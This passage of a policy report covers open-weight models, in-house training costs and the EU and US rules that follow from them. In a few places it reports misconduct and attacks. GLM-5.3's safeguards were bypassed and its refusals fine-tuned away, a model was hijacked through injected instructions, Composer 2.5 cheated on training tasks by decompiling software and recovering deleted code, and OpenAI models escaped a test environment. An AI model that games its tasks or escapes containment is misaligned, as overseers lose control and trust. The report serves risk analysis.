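The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI recorded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so the test measured the model's refusals rather than its ability to help make a weapon.

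In ordinary science, GLM-5.2 is close to the frontier. It scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading American models scored between 79% and 83%. It was further behind in hacking, scoring 39% on a set of security challenges where the American models scored between 48% and 71%. But doing well on science exams doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

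CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, has the overall ability of a closed model from December 2025. Several developers added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse that year as a precaution, so GLM-5.2 has probably reached the level of ability that prompted them. This is an inference from general ability, and a direct test of biological skill could show that it is wrong.

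### Real attacks so far

Public evidence of serious attacks with open-weight models is scarce. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert for this observation, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of major attacks traced to downloadable models counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But an investigator who finds malicious software on a victim's computer usually can't tell which model wrote it, and when the model is self-hosted, no provider has records that could settle the question. Attackers may also need months to build new tools into their operations.

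Axios mentions one possible case of an attack using an open-weight model. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions. An open-source agent can run on a rented closed model, so the attack may not have involved open weights. The clearest documented harm from self-hosted models is still Mali's surveillance system, which is not a hacking attack in the usual sense.

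### Removing safeguards, and filtering what a model learns

Users can remove the safeguards on a model they download. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai equipped GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems, leaving only the trained refusals.

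Those refusals are often weak even in unmodified models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits without giving a reason. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the protected versions of Claude. A user who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. AISI says this is often easy, and Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

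A company that uses AI for legitimate purposes has more reason to worry about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. A bank that processes loan applications from strangers is an obvious target. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded, but CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American models. Open-weight models may therefore be getting safer for ordinary organisations to use, even as they become more useful to criminals.

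Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than it took to defeat safeguards added after pretraining.

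That is the best result so far for a protection that survives download, but the attack it withstood was cheap. By the approximation used earlier for the bank's fine-tuning, it took less computation than the bank's job:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That costs about $35 at $3 an hour for a chip. A government weapons programme could spend far more, and it would have experts who already have the missing knowledge. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. So filtering may be most useful against novices, who don't know what to supply.

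Filtering training data is a less promising way to limit a model's hacking ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and customers pay for models that are good at programming. A developer could leave out the kind of hacking practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, but it could hardly remove everything a hacker would find useful and still sell a coding assistant.

### The hardware it takes

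A user who has the weights still needs enough memory to hold them. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes:

(2.8 × 10^12) × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

Holding that much data takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Akash Network's lower estimate of about 16 chips is for the newer H200, which has 141 gigabytes, so the full set would have about 700 gigabytes free after loading the published file.

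Smaller models need far less hardware. According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base of about 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2. Z.ai published a reduced version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* covers both models. The table compares them with the 32-billion-parameter model that the bank might fine-tune, again assuming 4 bits per parameter and $3 an hour per chip.

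| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips, before working memory | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $1,296 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | 350 GB | 5 | $360 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2, with nothing to spare | $144 |
| The bank's model | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 | $72 |

These are minimum figures. Storing a model at 4 bits can make it less accurate if its developer trained it at higher precision, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, which doubles the memory. GLM-5.3 is the most dangerous model in the table but not the largest. It builds complete exploits, which Kimi K3 failed to do, and needs about a quarter of the hardware that Kimi K3 needs.

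Renting five or ten chips for a week costs a few thousand dollars, which a criminal group or many individuals could afford. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, an essay by a software developer, argues that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night against real services. The rental price supports the essay's claim about cost, but the essay is one person's opinion, and the published hacking results are for the full model, not Flash.

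The bank's model would fit on a good home graphics card. It can read loan applications well and is much less useful to an attacker than GLM-5.3, but that gap may not last. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a home computer could run a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. Epoch AI's finding was about general performance, however, and hacking could take longer.

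## Does in-house training create new frontier developers?

Very few organisations can afford to create a new model near the frontier, although running a downloaded one takes only a few chips. In-house training could still add to frontier risk if some companies move from small adaptations to frontier-scale runs, or if demand from companies that train in-house helps the developers who publish weights.

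### What each kind of training costs

The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, cost around $490 million. That is Epoch AI's figure, as *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports. Epoch AI's estimates charge each run for its share of the hardware's price and for energy. An organisation that had to rent chips would pay more. At $3 an hour and 30% of peak speed, the rates used earlier for the bank, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost:

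(5 × 10^26) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3,600) × $3 ≈ $1.4 billion

The final training run is a small part of what a new model costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending disclosed by two much smaller Chinese companies when they went public shows a similar pattern. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million.

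Frontier training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubling each year. The chart covers only models with a public cost estimate, so it could easily miss the most expensive recent ones.

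Continued pretraining is far cheaper. A trillion tokens on a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost about $540,000 in chip rental. If experiments multiply that by four to ten, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the project would cost between $2 million and $6 million, plus salaries.

| Training | Computation | Chip rental for the final run | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the bank's model | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | $54 | Almost any organisation |
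| Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | About $540,000 | Most large companies and many start-ups |
| A frontier run like Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About $1.4 billion | A handful of technology companies, and some governments |

The last column is a judgement, because there seems to be no count of organisations with the money for each kind of training. For the most expensive kind, Epoch AI names five companies as the frontier of AI computing in late 2025. One of them, OpenAI, has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, including the computing used to serve its customers. For less expensive kinds, skilled staff are probably scarcer than money.

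More companies will reach today's frontier scale as costs fall. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of them will come from the same few developers. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP will also be far behind the frontier by 2030.

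### Beating a frontier model at one task

A company can beat a frontier model at the company's own tasks without a frontier-scale training run. The best-documented case is Cursor's programming model, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares it with Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model it started from, and with the leading closed models of early 2026.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
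|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also trained Composer in the same software it uses for the test, which gave the model an advantage.

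Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on Cursor's own CursorBench, but about 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14 on Terminal-Bench, which are public programming tests. These gains are based on Cursor's scores for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's own scores for the model are higher, and using them reduces the gains on the public tests to about 1 and 11 points.

The successor, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at high settings at 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. Most customers will care more about the price than the four-point deficit.

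Cursor's published results for Composer 2 cover only programming, so they can't show whether its general or dangerous abilities also rose. But programming overlaps with hacking, and some tasks in the public tests can look suspicious. OpenAI's safety filters made GPT-5.4 refuse five Terminal-Bench tasks, and Cursor counted those refusals as failures.

The training of Composer 2.5 offers a stronger hint. Cursor deleted features from working software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model learned to cheat. In one task it found a leftover cache, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a program, turning machine-readable code back into something like source code, to reconstruct the missing part. Security researchers and attackers use the same methods on software whose source code they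 can't see.

Those two incidents suggest that what a company trains a model to do matters more than whether it does the training in-house. They don't measure hacking ability, though, and GLM-5.3's much larger jump came after deliberate practice at hacking. The bank's model would get no such practice from loan applications. A company that trains a model for long programming tasks should test it for hacking too, even if it never intends to sell a security product.

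### How Cursor became a developer

Cursor began as a code editor that sold access to other companies' models. It released its first agentic coding model, Composer, in October 2025. A Cursor researcher said the work had focused on reinforcement learning. Willison noted at the time that the researcher was evasive when people asked whether Composer started from an open-weight model. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up the reinforcement learning more than twentyfold.

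Composer 2, released in March 2026, added continued pretraining. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, which a developer discovered from an internal label in Cursor's responses. A co-founder acknowledged the omission, according to Particle News. A regulator or customer who relied on the announcement would not have known that Cursor had built on another company's model and inherited its flaws.

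By then "adaptation" was a modest word for what Cursor was doing. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, The Decoder reports. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 extends, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was the other 15%, the total for Composer 2.5 was:

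(3 × 10^24) ÷ 0.15 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a minimum, because the figure excludes K2.5's further training. Cursor's own 85% would have cost about $48 million at the rental rates above, and probably more, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts Cursor's annualised revenue near $2.6 billion by June, so it could afford that, but a frontier programme costing several billion dollars would have been much harder to afford.

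Cursor wanted to go further with its training but was "bottlenecked by compute", it said when announcing a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026. The deal gave it access to Colossus, the data centres that SpaceX had acquired with xAI. It also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

The two companies started training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the computation of Composer 2.5. By the estimate above, that is at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or two-fifths of Grok 4's total. A co-founder said the model was comparable in size to Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models and would work beyond coding, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Within about a year, Cursor had gone from adapting another developer's model for coding to helping train a general-purpose model at close to frontier scale.

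SpaceX then released the joint work under its own brand. Grok 4.5, trained with Cursor on tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 chips, came out in July. Musk called it "an Opus-class model". Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top model family, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceX released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and completed its purchase of Cursor two days later. The same day, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

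Grok 4.7 narrowed the gap. It has a new, larger base model and was trained for longer with reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours. In Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, it scored 64.0% in electrical engineering, against 56.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, and was slightly ahead on one of the software tests. It was well behind on long tasks in a computer terminal, with 37.6% against 57.9%. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't separate Cursor's contribution from the effect of more chips.

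So Cursor, the main exception to narrow in-house training, did not become an additional frontier developer. Its staff, data and methods strengthened xAI, which was already a frontier developer and had the largest known training run. Cursor might have become an independent frontier developer if another investor had supplied the chips, but it needed SpaceX because the chips cost so much.

Companies that train at this scale also take on safety work that providers used to do for them. Cursor trains its models in isolated virtual machines and controls their internet access through a proxy that can block requests. It used monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 cheating. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI's experimental models escaped from their test environment in July.

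### Microsoft and Harvey

Microsoft started from a much stronger position than Cursor. It already had access to OpenAI's models through its investment in the company, but in August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model that its own AI division had trained from start to finish. Microsoft said it trained the model on about 15,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If the chips ran for two months at 30% of peak speed, training took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for Composer 2.5 and about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

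A new agreement with OpenAI that October left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. Microsoft is more likely to become a new frontier developer than any ordinary customer because it has its own data centres and enormous revenue. Its reasons for training its own models resemble those of ordinary customers, since it had depended heavily on one supplier that also competed with it. But very few companies worried about such dependence could spend as much to reduce it.

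Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, chose lighter adaptation, working with OpenAI in 2024 to customise a model for American case law. OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, but OpenAI was promoting its customisation service, and a lawyer can prefer an answer that turns out to be wrong. In 2025 Harvey began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well.

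Choosing among model suppliers can improve performance as much as training does. On a legal test named after Harvey, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%, Fable 5.1 6.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5%, according to Cursor's figures. A company that supplies law firms and could switch between these models would have little reason to build its own frontier model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Even if few organisations can train near the frontier today, falling costs might change that. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens when everyone's money buys more AI each year. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation that depends on hardware prices, f_h. The computation then produces a level of performance that depends on the quality of the algorithms, f_a:

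performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more organisations can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each organisation also gets better performance for the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect. Small developers gain abilities that only the leaders once had, while the leaders move on to new ones.

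The paper gives rates that make a worked example possible. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, they reduce the cost of a given result to 28% of its previous level each year:

2^(−1/2) × 2^(−12/9) ≈ 0.28

A dollar buys about 3.6 times as much training each year. Two cases in the paper fit this rate fairly well. Training an image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an improvement of about 3.8 times a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, an improvement of about 3.2 times a year.

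Suppose the rate also applies to a frontier model that costs $490 million to train today.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Today's price of what $490 million will buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $490 million | $490 million |
| 1 | $137 million | $1.7 billion |
| 2 | $39 million | $6.2 billion |
| 3 | $11 million | $22 billion |
| 4 | $3 million | $79 billion |

In three years, a company with $11 million could train a model that matches today's frontier model, while someone with $10,000 would have to wait about eight and a half years. By the third year, a leader that kept its budget flat would have a model that would cost $22 billion to train today. Leaders have been raising their budgets by about 3.5 times a year, so the gap in computation would widen much faster than the table shows.

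The performance effect is discouraging for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI. The access effect matters more for public safety, because a criminal only needs a model good enough to break into a hospital's computers, even if better models exist. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix vulnerabilities before weaker models can be used to exploit them. That may work for software, but it is less reassuring in biology, where a better model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

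They also warn that leaders can lose their advantage when an ability reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending barely improves accuracy and everyone else catches up. If finding ordinary software flaws has a similar ceiling, defenders could not count on staying ahead indefinitely.

The example assumes that people can use only the models they train, but Pilz and colleagues note later in the paper that published weights let others skip the investment. At the rate above, a company with $11 million would wait three years to train a comparable model itself, whereas open-weight models with similar abilities have recently appeared within four to ten months. Training by small organisations therefore adds little to access as long as large developers keep publishing their weights.

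### Could ordinary adopters still help criminals?

Criminals can already download the same public weights, so banks that use those weights could add to the danger only indirectly. Their money could pay for the next open-weight model, their support could discourage governments from restricting releases, their staff could take training skills elsewhere, or they could publish altered models of their own.

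Money is the most plausible of these for large customers. Particle News reports that Moonshot said it had authorised Cursor's use of Kimi through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks, so at least some adopters have a business relationship with the developer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists licensing fees and paid access to models among the five ways that Chinese AI companies earn money. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, so each large customer matters more to them.

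Z.ai's accounts show how much one customer could do. Final runs took 12.3% of the $216 million it spent on research computing in the year to June 2025:

0.123 × $216 million ≈ $27 million

A single customer paying that much a year could have funded every final training run. GLM-5.3 probably cost more than Z.ai's models of that period, and a customer's payments also have to cover serving costs. Still, a company like Cursor could noticeably increase an open-weight developer's budget. The bank that downloads a model for free contributes nothing unless it buys support or a licence.

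It is much harder to tell whether a developer would stop publishing models if such customers disappeared. Chinese AI companies also earn money from consumer apps, government work, advertising and cloud services. Alibaba can profit from an open model whenever the model brings customers to its cloud. Without business demand, developers would gain less from publishing, but some would probably continue.

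The evidence for a political effect is clearer. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and because many businesses have sensitive data that they can't send to one. Companies now give the same reasons for bringing AI in-house. Another goal of the plan was for American open models to become global standards, so business demand was only part of the case. As more companies rely on downloaded models, a government that wanted to restrict new releases would face more opposition.

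In Cursor's case, trained people have already spread frontier skills. When SpaceX bought the company, it added $23.4 billion in share awards tied to employees' future service, on top of the $42.5 billion purchase price recorded in its accounts, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The awards are a large sum to spend on keeping people from leaving. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 improvements in training efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed jobs, because leading developers had stopped publishing their methods.

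Most of these people will move to other technology companies, which have the chips needed to use their skills. A criminal group could not train a frontier model even with an expert's help, but it could afford to use reinforcement learning to make an open-weight model better at one kind of attack. This seems the most worrying way for staff to spread risk, but no known attack has involved it.

The risk that ordinary businesses will publish new models is the easiest to dismiss. A bank has no reason to release a model tuned on its customers' loan files, and might break the law if it did. Cursor sells its Composer model through its own tools, but it has published a detailed technical report on the training and some of the low-level code that speeds up training on NVIDIA's newest chips. The report and code help legitimate researchers and companies far more than someone who only wants a model without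 safeguards, because thousands of such models are already available.

In-house adoption therefore adds to criminals' access mainly through a few large customers and through politics. To limit its own contribution, a company could rent an open-weight model from an American host instead of paying the developer directly. The political effect would remain, and the host might still share its revenue with the developer.

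### Distillation

Open-weight developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers. They get those answers through the closed providers' customers. The answers can show how to break down a problem as well as the solution, so the weaker model learns methods that its developer would otherwise have to discover through experiments.

Training one model on another's output is common and often harmless. Cursor says that it and SpaceX used Grok 4.5 to regenerate many of the worked examples for Grok 4.6, then filtered out the faulty ones. The dispute is about companies that train on output from a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. This practice isn't confined to China. Musk admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI's Cursor cutoff makes the ultimate business case for open-source AI*.

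Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Copying Claude on that scale costs very little compared with a frontier training run. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, which would cost $260,000 at $10 per million. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or $14,000 of chip time. The developer would still need a capable base model, and 13 million answers can't teach it everything that Claude can do.

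In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

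The spending data don't settle that disagreement. A company that copies from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as this predicts, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to support a conclusion. They also note that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this weak evidence of copying because Z.ai could have collected Claude's answers from ordinary web pages.

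Distillation can spread capability even while customers keep renting. A developer can copy only from a model it can query, so the covert campaigns use the same rented access as legitimate customers. Providers can write stronger terms for a known customer, as OpenAI has done with SpaceX, but contracts won't stop someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names. Every business that chooses a cheap open-weight model over a closed one makes that copying more profitable.

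## Do AI laws and compute controls reach models trained or run in-house?

Governments can't recall a model once its weights are public, but they can regulate the companies that train large models and restrict sales of the chips those companies need. Most of these rules depend on how much computation a company uses for training, so they apply to a few large developers and hardly at all to a company that downloads or fine-tunes a model.

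### Why governments regulate computation

Compute governance means using chips, data centres or amounts of computation to find and regulate AI development. Training data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while chips are physical goods with very few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over those three companies has some say over who can train a frontier model.

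Frontier training also needs so many chips at once that they are hard to hide. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 195,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days. The chips alone would draw about 137 megawatts, more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes.

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text in its training can estimate the computation:

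training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

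If all of Kimi K2's trillion or so parameters had worked on every token, training would have taken about 10^26 FLOP.

Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens of a company's documents would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/155,000 of the computation in Kimi K2's original training. This is the same amount as the bank's fine-tune, because the bank's model also uses 32 billion parameters for each token.

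Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe this kind of estimate, which is based on the model's architecture, and another based on the hardware. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. The table shows how many H100s each amount of training would need, based on the same calculation in reverse.

| Training run or legal threshold | Computation | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
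|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | One chip, for 18 hours |
| EU threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 39 |
| Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 75 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | At least 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,800 |
| Threshold in US state laws | 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 |
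| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 195,000 |

A regulator would almost certainly notice 39,000 chips working together for three months, but would be very unlikely to notice a bank using one chip overnight.

### Which companies the rules cover

The next table shows how the main European and American rules treat three kinds of in-house AI as of December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Self-hosting a downloaded model | Fine-tuning one | Training a model only for oneself |
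|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | No duties for the model itself | Duties only after a significant change | Exempt if purely internal, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not covered | Not covered at ordinary scale | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered at ordinary scale | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |
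| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in 2027 | Not covered | Not covered at ordinary scale | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |
| Federal order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | Not covered | Not covered | May volunteer a new frontier model |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Pending | Not covered | Unclear if the base model exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |

The EU's AI Act places duties on a general-purpose model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, even if they sell no API access. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, sets out the thresholds. The Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it is built for a narrow task such as transcribing speech. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25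 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing such risk.

Every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

A bank that self-hosts GLM-5.2 is not the model's provider under the EU AI Act. The original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it explicitly excludes the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product for European customers may have to take on those duties. The Act's separate rules for particular uses of AI, such as assessing creditworthiness, apply wherever the model came from.

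A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the EU AI Act) exempts a company's purely internal use of a model it trained, provided the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A bank that uses its model to read loan applications would probably fail both conditions, since this is part of a service to customers and affects whether they get a loan. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations. But those obligations normally begin when a provider puts a model on the market, so it isn't clear what a company must do if it trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never releases it.

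Developers who publish open-weight models can avoid much of the documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence must let anyone use, change and distribute the model, the developer can't charge for commercial use, and the model must not pose systemic risk. A bank that keeps its tuned model private can't use this exemption.

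### The EU's one-third test

A company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission presumes when the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test can apply even when an organisation modifies a model for its own purposes, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP, or 52,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune above. Continuing its pretraining on a trillion tokens would add only about 6% to the original compute.

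Many developers don't publish how much computation they used to train their models. If a company adapting a model can't estimate that figure, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields, another law firm. At $3 an hour for each chip, a third of Kimi K2's computation costs about $2.8 million, while a third of 10^23 FLOP costs about $94,000. A company may therefore become a provider after a fairly modest project if the original model's computation is unknown.

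According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a company whose modification makes it a provider has to meet obligations only for that modification. The European Commission expected few companies to become providers this way, and its *General FAQ* describes this as happening "only in exceptional circumstances".

The test sets a very high threshold when the base model is very large. A third of Grok 4's computation is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could add more computation than Kimi K2 and Composer 2.5 took together without reaching the threshold. Far less computation could make a model much better at hacking. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission assesses significant changes case by case, so the Commission could still act below one-third.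 But it would first have to learn of the change, and a bank that tunes a model privately has no general duty to report it.

### Applying the test to Cursor

Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the exceptional cases. If about a quarter of its computation came from the Kimi base, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor added three times as much as it started with:

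0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

That is nine times the one-third threshold. Robinson had some reason to emphasise Cursor's own work, because the company had just been criticised for not mentioning Kimi. But a modifier reaches the threshold when it contributes a quarter of the total, so Cursor would have had to overstate its share threefold for the result to change. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot also mentioned Cursor's continued pretraining and "high-compute" reinforcement learning.

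If Cursor offers Composer 2 to customers in the EU, it is a provider of a general-purpose model under the Commission's test. Cursor could argue that a programming model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but that argument seems weak because Composer 2 was developed from a general model and writes text as well as code, a much wider range of tasks than transcribing speech.

Composer 2 probably also passes the threshold for systemic risk. If its base took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is:

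(3 × 10^24) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Neither Kimi K2's training computation nor Cursor's share of that minimum exceeds 10^25 FLOP on its own. But the Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, which suggests adding the two. Cursor's 85% share of the computation behind Composer 2.5 is nearly six times the base model's share, and 17 times the threshold of one third of that share.

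These calculations use the Commission's guidelines, which explain how it interprets the Act but don't bind the EU's courts. The calculations also show that Cursor was unusual. The law covers it because it sells a heavily modified model to others, whereas most companies that fine-tune a model neither modify it that heavily nor sell it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that define frontier models in nearly identical ways, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices above, a run of that size costs about $280 million.

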